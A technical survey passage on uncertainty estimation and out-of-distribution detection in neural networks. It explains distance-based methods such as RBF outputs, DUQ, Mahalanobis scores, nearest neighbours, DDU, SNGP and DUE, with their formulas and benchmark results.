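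*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) measures disagreement between ensemble members by how much pooling their predictions reduces the loss. Disagreement fell in proportion to N^−γ, where N is the number of parameters and γ was between 0.08 and 0.20, so a tenfold increase in model size reduced it by 17% to 37%. The same increase reduced the error left after pooling, which includes the mistakes all members share, by an estimated 32% to 53%. Disagreement would then reveal a larger share of the total error in larger models, although this conclusion depends on an uncertain estimate of the lowest possible loss.

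Training large models several times takes a lot of compute, so practitioners often let ensemble members share most of their training. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that members that split halfway through training disagreed about 63% less than fully independent ones. Among members that split at the same late point, those that trained only small add-on matrices (LoRA adapters) disagreed two to four times less than those that trained all their weights.

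## Output layers that score distance to the training data

Disagreement between networks does not necessarily increase with distance from the training data. A more direct remedy is to make the output depend on that distance. For one old type of classifier, this guarantees low confidence beyond an explicit distance.

### A radial basis function network becomes uniform at a known distance

A radial basis function (RBF) network compares an input x with every training point x_l. The logit of class k is

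f_k(x) = Σ_l a_kl exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²)

The exponential is 1 when the input equals the training point and falls toward zero as the distance between them grows. The width parameter γ sets how fast it falls, and training sets the weights a_kl.

Alongside their theorem about ReLU networks, Hein and colleagues proved that an RBF network becomes nearly uniform far from the data. Let r be the distance from x to the nearest training point, and let A be the largest value of Σ_l |a_kl − a_jl| over all pairs of classes k and j. Every class probability is within ε of 1/K if

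r² ≥ (1/γ) log( A / log(1 + Kε) )

This holds because none of the exponentials exceeds exp(−γr²), so no two logits differ by more than A exp(−γr²). The condition keeps this difference below log(1 + Kε), so every probability stays within ε of 1/K.

With γ = 1, A = 20, ten classes and ε = 0.01, any input at least 2.3 away from every training point has a confidence of at most 0.11, since √(log(20/log(1.1))) ≈ 2.3. Raising A to 2,000 increases the distance only to 3.2, but lowering γ to 0.01 while keeping A at 20 increases it to 23.

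The theorem requires no outliers or assumptions about slopes, and it holds both inside and outside the pixel range. However, the logits must have no offsets, because offsets would leave a fixed gap between the classes at any distance.

The drawback is that the distance between raw images is a poor measure of how similar their content is. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, note that such kernel methods never scaled to high-dimensional data because they lacked a kernel that works well on it. Hein and colleagues called proving a similar result for neural networks a very important open problem. CCU later provided such a proof, but its densities still depend on distances between rescaled pixels.

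### Far-away inputs can have familiar features

An output layer can also measure distance between features, φ(x), instead of pixels. The proof still works, but r is now a distance in feature space. The theorem therefore applies to inputs far from the training data only if their features are also far from those of the training data, and ordinary training does not ensure this.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues give an example with two input variables, both drawn from a standard Gaussian, where the label depends only on the sign of the first. A network can reach the best possible accuracy with features that ignore the second variable. The input (1, 1000) then has the same features as (1, 0), so every output computed from those features is the same. Whether this is a fault depends on what the second variable represents. An absurd value deserves a warning if the variable is part of a medical record,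 but probably not if it is the temperature on a distant planet.

Like a Bayesian last layer, a distance-based output layer usually detects scaled inputs more easily than unfamiliar photographs, because feature collapse can place the photographs' features among those of a training class.

### DUQ: one centroid per class

Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), the method of van Amersfoort and colleagues, puts an RBF output on top of learned features. It compares the input with one centroid e_c per class instead of every training example:

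K_c(x) = exp( −‖W_c φ(x) − e_c‖² / (2nσ²) )

Here W_c is a learned matrix for class c, n is the number of entries in a centroid, and σ is a length scale. DUQ predicts the class with the largest K_c and uses that value as its measure of certainty. The K_c need not add up to 1, so they can all be near zero, as they are when an input is far from every centroid and fits none of the classes.

One training step goes as follows:

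1. Compute K_c for a batch of labelled images. A separate yes-or-no cross-entropy for each class pushes K_c towards 1 for the correct class and towards 0 for the others.
2. Add the penalty λ(‖∇ₓ Σ_c K_c‖² − 1)², which keeps the gradient of the summed outputs close to length 1, and update the network.
3. Move each centroid slightly towards the average of W_c φ(x) over the batch's images of that class.

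The penalty discourages gradients longer than 1, which would let the output change abruptly, and gradients shorter than 1, which would make the output insensitive to the input. But it controls sensitivity only along the gradient. For a CIFAR image, the features can still collapse in the 3,071 perpendicular directions. Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge this gap and call their explanation of why the penalty works speculative.

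The penalty helped in the DUQ experiments. For a CIFAR-10 classifier tested against SVHN, DUQ's AUROC was 92.7% with the penalty and 86.1% without it, compared with 90.6% for a softmax network and 93.3% for an ensemble of five. For a clothing classifier tested against handwritten digits, DUQ reached 95.5%, compared with 84.3% for the softmax network and 86.1% for the ensemble, but the penalty added less than one percentage point.

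On CIFAR-10, the penalty lowered accuracy from 94.2% to 93.2%. It also raised the time per training epoch from 27 to 103 seconds, about the same as for an ensemble of five networks. Prediction takes only 25% longer than with a single softmax network.

DUQ has been hard to scale. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that training with the penalty did not produce a reasonably good model on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. Replacing the penalty with spectral normalization, which limits how far each layer can stretch its input, made training possible. Hofman and colleagues still use the original penalty, with λ = 0.5, in their 2026 benchmark.

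### Distances can cancel in the softmax

A prototype classifier, which is simpler still, represents each class by the average features of its training examples and picks the class with the nearest average. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) found in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* that such a classifier can match the accuracy of the original softmax when it uses a trained network's features. It can also learn a new class without retraining, by averaging the features of a few examples.

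If the logit of class k is −‖φ − μ_k‖², where μ_k is the class average, the softmax can still be overconfident on an outlier far from every class, because it depends only on the differences between the squared distances. Suppose there is a single feature, the two class averages are 0 and 2, and an outlier has the feature value −3. The squared distances are 9 and 25, so the logits are −9 and −25, and the confidence is within one millionth of 1.

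Expanding the square shows that this always happens. The term ‖φ‖² is the same for every class and cancels, so the gap between logits is linear in φ, as in an ordinary last layer. On ReLU features, this brings back asymptotic overconfidence, as would dividing DUQ's outputs by their sum. An RBF network avoids the problem because its logits are the exponentials themselves. In the example, exp(−9) and exp(−25) are both almost zero, and using them as logits gives a confidence of 0.50003.

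The remaining methods keep the distance as a separate score and leave the class probabilities unchanged. They can flag an input as an outlier while the softmax still assigns it to "dog" with a probability of 0.9999. The score therefore helps only if the system checks it before using the prediction. Making the prediction itself uncertain takes a further step. For example, the score can be used to mix the softmax with a uniform prediction, as ProoD does with its discriminator.

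### The Mahalanobis score

Lee and colleagues measure distance relative to how much the features normally vary. Their score is the smallest squared Mahalanobis distance to any class average:

M(x) = min_k (φ(x) − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_k)

Σ is the covariance matrix of the features around their class averages, pooled over all classes. Suppose a class has its average at (0, 0), and its features have variance 4 horizontally and 0.25 vertically. The point (3, 0) is at Euclidean distance 3 from the average, and its Mahalanobis score is 9/4 = 2.25. The point (0, 1.5) is half as far away, but its score is 2.25/0.25 = 9 because it is three standard deviations from the average, compared with 1.5 for (3, 0).

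The method works on any trained classifier. Fitting it takes one pass through the training data and a matrix inversion, about as much computation as a last-layer Laplace approximation.

For a CIFAR-10 classifier tested against SVHN, Lee and colleagues report an AUROC of 89.9% for ordinary confidence and 93.9% for the Mahalanobis score. Two additions together raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC to 99.1%. One shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the score and then recomputes it, which separates outliers more clearly from images like the training data. The other combines scores from several layers.

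These additions need tuning. Lee and colleagues got the 99.1% AUROC by tuning them on 1,000 familiar images and 1,000 images from the same outlier set they tested on. When they used adversarially altered training images instead of the outliers, AUROC fell to 95.5%. For a CIFAR-100 classifier, the same change lowered it from 98.4% to 84.4%.

Meinke and Hein tested a version that uses only the last layer's features, with the size of the pixel shift tuned once on web pictures. It often did worse than ordinary confidence:

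| AUROC | Confidence | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 95.8% | 91.5% |
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 87.3% | 82.8% |
| CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | 78.6% | 59.9% |
| CIFAR-100 against smoothed noise | 73.4% | 90.6% |
| SVHN against CIFAR-10 | 95.4% | 97.1% |

They suggest that the missing layers and the lack of separate tuning for each outlier set explain the gap from the 2018 results. They also found that the CIFAR-10 results depended strongly on the size of the pixel shift. The score also has no worst-case robustness. Its AUROC for separating uniform noise from CIFAR-10 images was 100%, but attacks near the noise images reduced it to 0.0%.

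### Relative Mahalanobis distance

The poor result for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 fits an explanation by Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*. They split the score into contributions from separate directions in feature space. On this pair of datasets, outliers were farther away than familiar images only in the 120 directions with the largest variance, and about equally far away in the rest.

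Adding up distances along many uninformative directions can hide an informative one. Suppose an outlier lies three standard deviations from the mean in one direction and looks normal in 500 others. The first direction adds about 9 to its score, but the other 500 add about 500 to every image's score, with a standard deviation of 32, so a difference of 9 is barely noticeable.

Ren and colleagues therefore fit one more Gaussian to all the training features, ignoring the classes, and subtract the squared distance to it:

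relative distance to class k = (distance to class k) − (distance to the overall Gaussian)

In a direction that doesn't distinguish the classes, the two distances are nearly equal and cancel. For networks trained from scratch, AUROC changed as follows:

| | Confidence | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | 80.1% | 74.9% | 81.0% |
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 89.3% | 88.5% | 89.7% |
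| Genomics benchmark | 66.5% | 53.1% | 69.0% |

With the correction, the score mostly performs as well as ordinary confidence or slightly better. The correction matters less for large pretrained models fine-tuned on the task. With a fine-tuned vision transformer, the plain score reached 94.4% on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, and the relative score reached 93.1%.

The subtraction also makes the score less sensitive to distance. The averages of K classes differ along at most K − 1 dimensions, and the subtraction cancels the effect of movement in the other directions exactly. With ten classes and 512 features, the features can move any distance within a 503-dimensional subspace without changing the relative score.

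Another approach keeps the plain distance but adjusts the covariance matrix used to compute it. In *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025), this adjustment raised the average AUROC of a ResNet-18 on near-OOD tests from 68.8% to 79.8%.

### Nearest neighbours

The Mahalanobis score assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) rejected this assumption with a statistical test in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*. Their method instead stores the feature vector of each training image, scaled to length 1. The score of a new image is the distance from its scaled feature vector to the k-th nearest stored vector, with k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 1,000 for ImageNet.

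The nearest-neighbour score gave a CIFAR-10 classifier an average AUROC of 94.6% over five outlier sets, compared with 90.9% for confidence and 86.5% for the Mahalanobis score. On SVHN alone, though, the Mahalanobis score did better, with 97.8% against 95.5%. For an ImageNet classifier, the nearest-neighbour score reached 84.4% and the Mahalanobis score 55.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

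Storing 2,048 features for each of ImageNet's 1.3 million training images takes about 2.6 billion numbers. Using only a random 1% of the images worked just as well, with an AUROC of 84.6% and no measurable increase in prediction time. Training the network with a contrastive loss, which pulls the features of each class together, raised AUROC to 90.9%.

Scaling the features to length 1 is essential. For the contrastively trained network, it lowered FPR@95 by 61 points. Familiar images tend to have longer feature vectors than outliers, so without scaling, familiar images can lie farther from each other than outliers do.

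### Feature norms and Mahalanobis++

Feature length also explains much of the Mahalanobis score's inconsistency. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) tested the score with two ImageNet classifiers on NINCO, a set of photographs checked to contain none of the ImageNet classes. The more accurate classifier, a SwinV2 transformer, had an FPR@95 of 58.2%, against 31.3% for an older vision transformer.

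In the SwinV2 network, the length of the feature vectors varied far more, both within and between classes, than Gaussians with a shared covariance would allow. Images with long feature vectors got high distance scores and images with short ones got low distance scores, whether or not they were familiar. Outliers with short feature vectors were therefore scored as familiar. These include very simple images, such as a plain black square, which barely activate the network.

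The remedy, Mahalanobis++, divides every feature vector by its length before computing the averages, the covariance and the score. This lowered SwinV2's FPR@95 on NINCO from 58.2% to 31.3%. Müller and Hein also ran 17 tests with synthetic images that should be easy to detect, and counted a test as failed if FPR@95 was 10% or more. SwinV2 failed ten with the plain score and none with Mahalanobis++.

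Across 44 ImageNet classifiers and five outlier sets, the average FPR@95 was:

| Score | Plain features | Features scaled to length 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 52.7% | – |
| Nearest neighbours | – | 48.9% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8% | 38.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% | 34.9% |

Scaling improved the Mahalanobis score on all but three networks. Müller and Hein found that two of these three already had well-behaved feature lengths.

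The ranking of nearest neighbours and Mahalanobis here is the reverse of what Sun and colleagues found. Even for a ResNet-50, the architecture Sun and colleagues used in their ImageNet test, Müller and Hein measured an FPR@95 of 49.5% for the plain Mahalanobis score and 67.8% for nearest neighbours. The two ResNet-50s were trained differently, had accuracies of 80.9% and 75.1%, and were tested on different outlier sets. A ranking from one network may not hold for another, even with the same architecture.

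Scaling features to length 1 improves detection of real images but worsens detection of inputs far outside the pixel range. The plain Mahalanobis score grows without limit along a ray if some feature does. Scaled features approach a fixed point, so both Mahalanobis++ and the nearest-neighbour score level off. If the hidden layers have no offsets, multiplying the input by 1,000 doesn't change either score. An input can then be arbitrarily far from the training data and still get a score typical of it, provided its features point in the same direction as those of a training class.

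### DDU: density for outliers, softmax for ambiguity

An image can be hard to classify because it is unfamiliar or because it is ambiguous, like a scrawl that could be a 4 or a 9. DUQ cannot tell these cases apart. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) point out in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* that an ambiguous image lies between two centroids, and DUQ's exponential score falls so fast with distance that the image seems far from both.

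Their method, DDU, uses two separate scores. After training, it fits a Gaussian to the features of each class, with a separate average μ_k and covariance Σ_k, and computes the density

q(x) = Σ_k π_k N(φ(x); μ_k, Σ_k)

where π_k is the share of training images in class k and N is the Gaussian density. A low q marks an outlier. For inputs with a high q, the entropy of the ordinary softmax measures ambiguity. DDU needs no outliers, but the network must have residual connections and spectral normalization during training.

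Mukhoti and colleagues compared the methods on a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, averaging over 25 runs. SNGP replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process.

| | Softmax entropy | DUQ | SNGP | DDU | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC against SVHN | 94.4% | 93.7% | 94.0% | 97.9% | 97.7% |
| AUROC against CIFAR-100 | 89.4% | 85.9% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 92.1% |
| AUROC against Tiny ImageNet | 88.4% | 86.8% | 90.0% | 91.1% | 90.1% |
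| Accuracy | 96.0% | 94.6% | 96.0% | 96.0% | 96.6% |

DDU roughly matches the ensemble using one network and one pass, while DUQ performs worse than the plain softmax. The gains are again larger on house numbers than on CIFAR-100.

A separate covariance for each class is hard to estimate when there are many classes. ImageNet has about 1,300 images per class, too few to determine the covariance of 2,048 features. Mukhoti and colleagues report that DDU matched an ensemble on one ImageNet test, but Müller and Hein write that nobody has yet made such mixtures work as an add-on to existing ImageNet networks.

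DDU's performance also depends on the network's architecture. Mukhoti and colleagues trained several networks on a mixture of clear and ambiguous digits and tested them on pictures of clothing. The feature densities of digits and clothing did not overlap with a spectrally normalized ResNet-18, but they overlapped with LeNet and VGG-16, which have no residual connections, so no threshold could separate digits from clothing in those networks. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, the 2026 survey, recommends single-pass methods like DUQ and DDU where speed is critical, but cautions that their reliability depends on the choice of architecture and training.

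## Preserving input distances through the hidden layers

Distance-based outputs such as DUQ and DDU work only if unfamiliar inputs have unfamiliar features. Two methods try to ensure this by limiting how much the hidden layers can distort distances, and then put a Gaussian process on the features. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) introduced the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP). *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) introduced deterministic uncertainty estimation (DUE).

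### Feature collapse

An output layer cannot distinguish inputs with identical features, and it has difficulty distinguishing inputs with nearly identical features. Suppose inputs have two coordinates, and two classes lie around (−1, 0) and (1, 0). The second coordinate does not help separate the classes, so a network might learn the features (x₁, 0.001x₂). An outlier at (1, 5) is 5 units from the nearest class centre, but its features, (1, 0.005), are only 0.005 from the centre's. The features of training examples vary more than that, so a score based on feature distance rates the outlier as typical.

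Van Amersfoort and colleagues showed this with two clusters of points in the plane. An ordinary network squashed the plane almost into a line and mapped a point far from both clusters to the same place as one of the clusters. They also proved that deep kernel learning encourages collapse. Its training loss includes the penalty log det(K + σ²I), where K holds the kernel values between the features of all training inputs and σ² is the noise variance. With two training inputs, a kernel value k between them and σ² = 0.1, the determinant is 1.21 − k². It falls from 1.21 when the features are far apart to 0.21 when they coincide, so merging the features lowers the penalty.

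### A two-sided bound for residual networks

A map h is Lipschitz if it never stretches distances by more than some constant factor L₂. It is bi-Lipschitz if it also never shrinks them below some positive factor L₁:

L₁‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂‖x − x′‖

The upper limit prevents a tiny change in the input from moving the features a long way. The lower limit rules out collapse.

Residual networks offer a simple way to get both limits. A residual block outputs x + g(x): a skip connection passes the input along unchanged, and a branch g computes what to add. Suppose the branch never stretches distances by more than a factor α < 1, and take two inputs at distance d:

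1. The skip connection keeps them exactly d apart.
2. The outputs of the branch differ by at most αd.
3. If this difference points directly against the one from the skip connection, (1 − α)d remains. If it points the same way, the total is (1 + α)d.

A stack of B blocks therefore multiplies distances by a factor between (1 − α)ᴮ and (1 + α)ᴮ. For ten blocks with α = 0.5, the limits are 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001 and 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58.

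The lower limit rules out exact collapse but is too weak to be much use for images. Two CIFAR images can be at most √3072 ≈ 55 apart, so the theorem guarantees a feature distance of only 0.054 between them. At that distance the Gaussian kernel exp(−distance²/2) is 0.9985, so the output layer would treat the two images as practically identical. A trained network may do much better than this worst case. Lowering α to 0.1 raises the lower limit to 0.35, but then each block can barely change its input.

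Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) state in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, their later account of SNGP, that the theorem also requires the input and the features to have the same number of dimensions. A Wide ResNet reduces a CIFAR image's 3,072 pixel values to 640 features, and no continuous map to fewer dimensions can keep all inputs distinct. Liu and colleagues therefore aim to preserve distances only approximately. They consider strict preservation impossible in practice and probably undesirable, since very tight limits push the network towards copying its input.

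### Spectral normalization

The largest factor by which a matrix W can stretch a vector is its spectral norm. ReLUs never increase distances, so a branch consisting of one linear layer and a ReLU stretches distances by at most the spectral norm of its weights. Spectral normalization keeps this norm below a chosen limit c. At each training step it uses power iteration:

1. Start with a vector v of length 1, usually the one left over from the previous training step.
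2. Multiply v by W and then by its transpose, and rescale the result to length 1. This turns v towards the direction that W stretches most. Repeat if necessary.
3. Take λ = ‖Wv‖ as the estimate of the spectral norm.
4. If λ is greater than c, replace W with cW/λ.

For example, suppose W stretches the first coordinate by 3 and the second by 0.5. If v starts at (0.71, 0.71), the first estimate is 2.15, and one round of step 2 raises it to 2.999. With c = 0.9, normalization changes the two factors to 0.9 and 0.15.

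Spectral normalization shrinks both factors by the same proportion, so it alone does not stop a layer from flattening a direction. A matrix with factors 0.9 and 0 also satisfies the limit, even though it flattens one direction completely. The skip connection provides the lower bound. In the example, x + Wx stretches the two coordinates by 1.9 and 1.15.

Networks without skip connections need a separate constraint. In *Distance-informed Neural Processes*, Venkataramanan and Denzler (2025) penalise each weight matrix if its smallest stretching factor falls below one limit or its largest exceeds another. They also replace the ReLU, which maps all negative numbers to zero, with an activation such as the leaky ReLU. Calculating the stretching factors exactly would take a lot of computation for large layers, so they estimate the two extremes with five to ten rounds of an iterative method.

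In convolutional networks, even the upper limit is only approximate. Van Amersfoort and colleagues note that power iteration is exact for fully connected layers and 1×1 convolutions, but the usual method for larger convolutions gives a lower bound on the norm, so the true norm can exceed c. Batch normalization, which rescales each channel, can stretch distances further. In trained Wide ResNets, van Amersfoort and colleagues found batch normalization factors of up to about 12, with 95% above 1. SNGP normalizes only the convolutions, while DUE also limits batch normalization.

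For DUE, van Amersfoort and colleagues set c to 3, the lowest value that did not noticeably reduce accuracy. A branch that can stretch distances by a factor of 3 can also cancel its input completely, since g(x) = −x needs a factor of only 1. The theorem therefore gives no positive lower bound at this setting, and only experiments can show whether features collapse.

### Why SNGP aims for uniform predictions

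Liu and colleagues justify SNGP with a minimax argument. Outside the region that the training data cover, the true class probabilities could be anything, so they choose the prediction with the smallest worst-case loss. Under cross-entropy loss, the uniform prediction is the unique best choice. With ten classes, its loss is log 10 ≈ 2.3 whichever class is correct, while a prediction that gives one class 0.91 and the others 0.01 each has a loss of 4.6 if one of the others is correct.

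The best prediction overall is then the mixture that CCU uses, which weights the uniform prediction by the probability that the input is unfamiliar. Liu and colleagues conclude that a good model must be distance-aware, because it has to judge whether an input belongs to the familiar region. Their argument does not determine which distance to use, and their definition requires only that it be meaningful for the data. They also treat nature as an adversary, though they acknowledge that a non-uniform prediction can be sensible when an unfamiliar class resembles a known one, for example when a classifier trained to recognize trucks is given an image of a pickup truck.

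### SNGP step by step

SNGP changes both the hidden layers and the output layer:

1. Train a residual network with spectral normalization. Let h(x) be its features.
2. Pass the features through D = 1,024 cosines: Φ(x) = √(2/D) cos(Wh(x) + b). The entries of W are random draws from a standard Gaussian, the entries of b are random angles, and neither changes during training. The inner product of Φ(x) and Φ(x′) approximates the kernel exp(−‖h(x) − h(x′)‖²/2). These cosines are called random Fourier features.
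3. Compute each logit as m_k = β_k·Φ(x), and learn the weights β_k together with the hidden layers.
4. Fit a last-layer Laplace approximation for each class, with Φ in place of the features and a prior variance of 1. SNGP adds up the curvature during the last epoch of training.
5. For a new input, adjust each logit for its variance with the probit formula, and apply the softmax.

Unlike an ordinary Bayesian last layer, this one receives cosines, which stay between −1 and 1. The logits are therefore bounded, so confidence cannot tend to 1 as an input is scaled up. In the 2020 version, Liu and colleagues averaged ten sampled predictions in step 5 instead of adjusting the logits. They later found that the two approaches perform about equally well.

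### Finitely many cosines do not forget the data

The exact Gaussian kernel is stationary, so using it would make the mean logits return to zero far from the training features, and the prediction would become uniform. Liu and colleagues rely on this behaviour to explain why SNGP becomes uncertain far from the data.

The approximation in step 2 does not have the same limit. For two distant inputs, the inner product of their 1,024 random cosine features fluctuates around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√1024 = 0.03. These errors can add up over thousands of training examples, so the mean logits need not approach zero. Cosines are also periodic, so if the hidden features move far enough along a straight line, all 1,024 cosines return arbitrarily close to their starting values, and so does the prediction, although the distance required would be enormous. Liu and colleagues saw periodic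 ripples in a one-dimensional example, but reported that a more accurate set of random features did not meaningfully improve their results.

A more practical problem is that SNGP has only 1,024 weights per class, and enough training data can determine all of them. If each example adds 0.001 to the curvature in some direction, the variance in that direction is 0.5 after 1,000 examples but 0.001 after a million. Distant inputs use the same 1,024 directions, so their variance shrinks too. Van Amersfoort and colleagues showed this in a regression problem with a gap in the data. The random-feature model's uncertainty in the gap was very high with 1,000 training points, but with a million it was as low there as on the data.

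### DUE replaces the cosines with inducing points

DUE uses the same kind of hidden layers but approximates the Gaussian process with inducing points, a small set of artificial points in feature space that summarise the training set. Training adjusts their positions along with the network's weights. Fitting an exact Gaussian process to n examples takes time proportional to n³; with m inducing points, this falls to m²n. Ten points were enough for CIFAR-10, and adding more did not improve accuracy or loss on the test data.

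As a new input's features move away from the inducing points, its kernel value with each of them falls to zero, so the prediction returns to the prior regardless of the number of training examples. In the regression problem above, DUE's uncertainty in the gap was similar with 1,000 and a million points. DUE learns a constant mean and separate kernel settings for each class, so the prior prediction is uniform only if these are the same for all classes.

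The following results are for a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. AUROC was calculated from the entropy of the prediction, except for DUQ, which used its own distance score.

| | Plain | DUQ | SNGP | DUE | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC against SVHN | 93.2% | 94.0% | 94.0% | 95.8% | 96.7% |
| Accuracy | 96.2% | 94.9% | 96.0% | 95.6% | 96.6% |
| Relative running time | 1 | 3.5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

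DUE took 107 seconds per training epoch, and the plain network took 103. Its advantage over SNGP is uncertain because Liu and colleagues measured 96.0% for SNGP on the same pair of datasets, using confidence as the score.

DUE can also be used for regression. Van Amersfoort and colleagues tested it on predicting how much a treatment would help each of about 750 patients, referring the most uncertain 10% of cases to an expert. The typical error on the remaining cases was 0.48, compared with 0.91 when they referred 10% at random. With an ensemble of five networks, the error was 0.76 when they referred the most uncertain cases and 1.14 when they referred cases at random.

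### How much spectral normalization adds

To show that deep kernel learning needs constrained features, van Amersfoort and colleagues tested two versions of it, each with and without the constraints. AUROC for distinguishing CIFAR-10 from SVHN was about 96% for both versions with the constraints, but 49.8% and 87.6% without them. The unconstrained models used VGG-19 instead of a Wide ResNet, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of spectral normalization.

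Liu and colleagues ran a cleaner test by adding each part of SNGP separately to the same network. In the text task, a classifier that sorted requests among 150 services had to detect requests that belonged to none of them. In the genomics task, a classifier trained on ten types of bacteria had to detect 60 types discovered later. The table gives the AUROC for each task.

| | Plain | Spectral normalization only | Gaussian process only | Both (SNGP) | Ensemble |
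|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 94.6% | 94.5% | 96.4% | 96.0% | 94.7% |
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 89.3% | 89.4% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 91.4% |
| CIFAR-100 against SVHN | 79.9% | 79.8% | 83.5% | 84.6% | 81.2% |
| CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | 79.5% | 79.3% | 79.7% | 79.8% | 81.4% |
| Text requests | 89.7% | 92.2% | 94.1% | 96.9% | 96.4% |
| Genomics | 64.0% | 65.8% | 65.4% | 67.2% | 67.1% |

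On images, nearly all of the gain comes from the Gaussian process layer. Spectral normalization makes no difference by itself, and the extra point it adds on CIFAR-100 against SVHN is within the variation between training runs. It helps more on text and genomics. (The text classifier was a transformer, whose attention layers raise Lipschitz problems of their own.)

The 2020 experiments had given more favourable results. Liu and colleagues measured the area under the precision–recall curve, another measure of detection whose best value is 1, and used a score that depends on the size of the logits as well as their differences. For CIFAR-100 against SVHN, the area was 0.882 for the plain network, 0.879 with spectral normalization, 0.876 with the Gaussian process and 0.923 with both. The two sets of experiments differ in several ways, so the score may not be the only reason their results differ.

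SNGP's effect on calibration is clearer. On CIFAR-100, it cut the calibration error from 0.107 to 0.030 with almost no loss of accuracy, and the Gaussian process alone reached 0.034. On ImageNet, SNGP cut the error from 0.032 to 0.013, and accuracy fell from 76.2% to 76.1%. SNGP also adds little time to each prediction. In the 2020 tests on CIFAR-10, it took 6.3 milliseconds per image, compared with 3.9 for the plain network and 38.1 for an ensemble of ten.

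### Distance between pixels is not distance in meaning

The bi-Lipschitz bound preserves Euclidean distance between images, which often has little to do with their content. Brightening every pixel value of a CIFAR image by 0.1 moves it a distance of 5.5. Changing a 5×5-pixel patch by 0.5 in each colour channel moves it only 4.3, though the patch might contain the detail that identifies the object.

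Liu and colleagues respond that a bound on pixel distance also implies a bound on any well-defined distance in meaning, with constants that depend on how much the two distances disagree. This guarantee is weak. For ten blocks at α = 0.5, the lower limit relative to pixel distance is only 0.001, and if two images differ 100 times as much in meaning as in pixels, the limit relative to meaning is 100 times smaller.

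Data augmentation can train a network to recognize which differences between inputs matter. AugMix, which trains on randomly altered copies of each image, raised the AUROC for distinguishing CIFAR-10 from SVHN from 96.4% to 97.8% in a network with a Gaussian process layer but no spectral normalization. With both AugMix and spectral normalization, the AUROC was 97.6%.

In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) suspect that the choice of distance explains why stronger constraints do not reliably give better uncertainty estimates. They trained digit classifiers with constraints of varying strength and tested them on rotated digits. The correlation between constraint strength and uncertainty quality was 0.58 for SNGP, −0.30 for DDU and −0.83 for DUQ. The networks had only three hidden layers of 100 units, and spectral normalization gives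 such a network a lower bound only if it has skip connections.

### Calibration when conditions change

A model should also become less certain when blur, rain or darkness makes it more likely to be wrong. Postels and colleagues tested this by measuring how well each uncertainty score separates correct predictions from mistakes, in conditions ranging from normal to severely degraded. AUROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen mistake gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct prediction. The last two rows are for networks that label every pixel of a street scene.

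| | Softmax entropy | SNGP | DDU | Dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 78.2% | 83.3% | 67.3% | 86.6% | 85.0% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-100 | 76.2% | 78.8% | 63.5% | 81.8% | 82.4% |
| Corrupted street photographs | 81.5% | 83.3% | 73.1% | 84.6% | 83.5% |
| Simulated drives | 85.4% | 85.3% | 46.7% | 84.3% | 86.3% |

Postels and colleagues describe SNGP as the only deterministic method that consistently beats softmax entropy, though the two performed equally well on the simulated drives. DDU did worse than chance on those drives. Its score in this test was feature density, which does not reflect whether an input lies near a decision boundary. DDU's designers intended density only for flagging outliers, so the result is mainly evidence against using a distance score alone to predict mistakes.

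### Does uncertainty really rise with distance?

For regression, a network's error can be guaranteed to stay within a bound that grows with distance from the training data. Suppose the true function changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, the network by at most 1, and the network's error at a training point is 0.1. At a distance of 0.5 from that point, the error is at most 0.1 + (2 + 1) × 0.5 = 1.6. In *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks*, Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh (2025) develop such bounds for K-DAREK, a network that combines spectrally normalized layers with splines (smooth curves made of polynomial pieces). They report that the bound was never violated on real regression datasets and that K-DAREK was about four times as fast as an ensemble. The guarantee depends on knowing how fast the true function can change, which cannot be established from the data alone.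 It also applies only to numerical error and does not make class probabilities uniform.

Testing whether a model is distance-aware requires choosing how to measure distance to the training data. The 2020 definition used the average squared distance to all training inputs, which can be misleading. If half of the training inputs are at −10 and half at 10, the average is 200 at the training inputs but 100 at 0, in the middle of the gap.

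*Draining Fictitious Knots* (Ataei, Khojasteh and Dhiman, 2026) instead uses the distance to the nearest reference point. It checks, at randomly chosen inputs, whether a small step directly away from that point raises the uncertainty or leaves it unchanged. The score is the share of inputs that pass, and a step in a random direction would pass about half the time.

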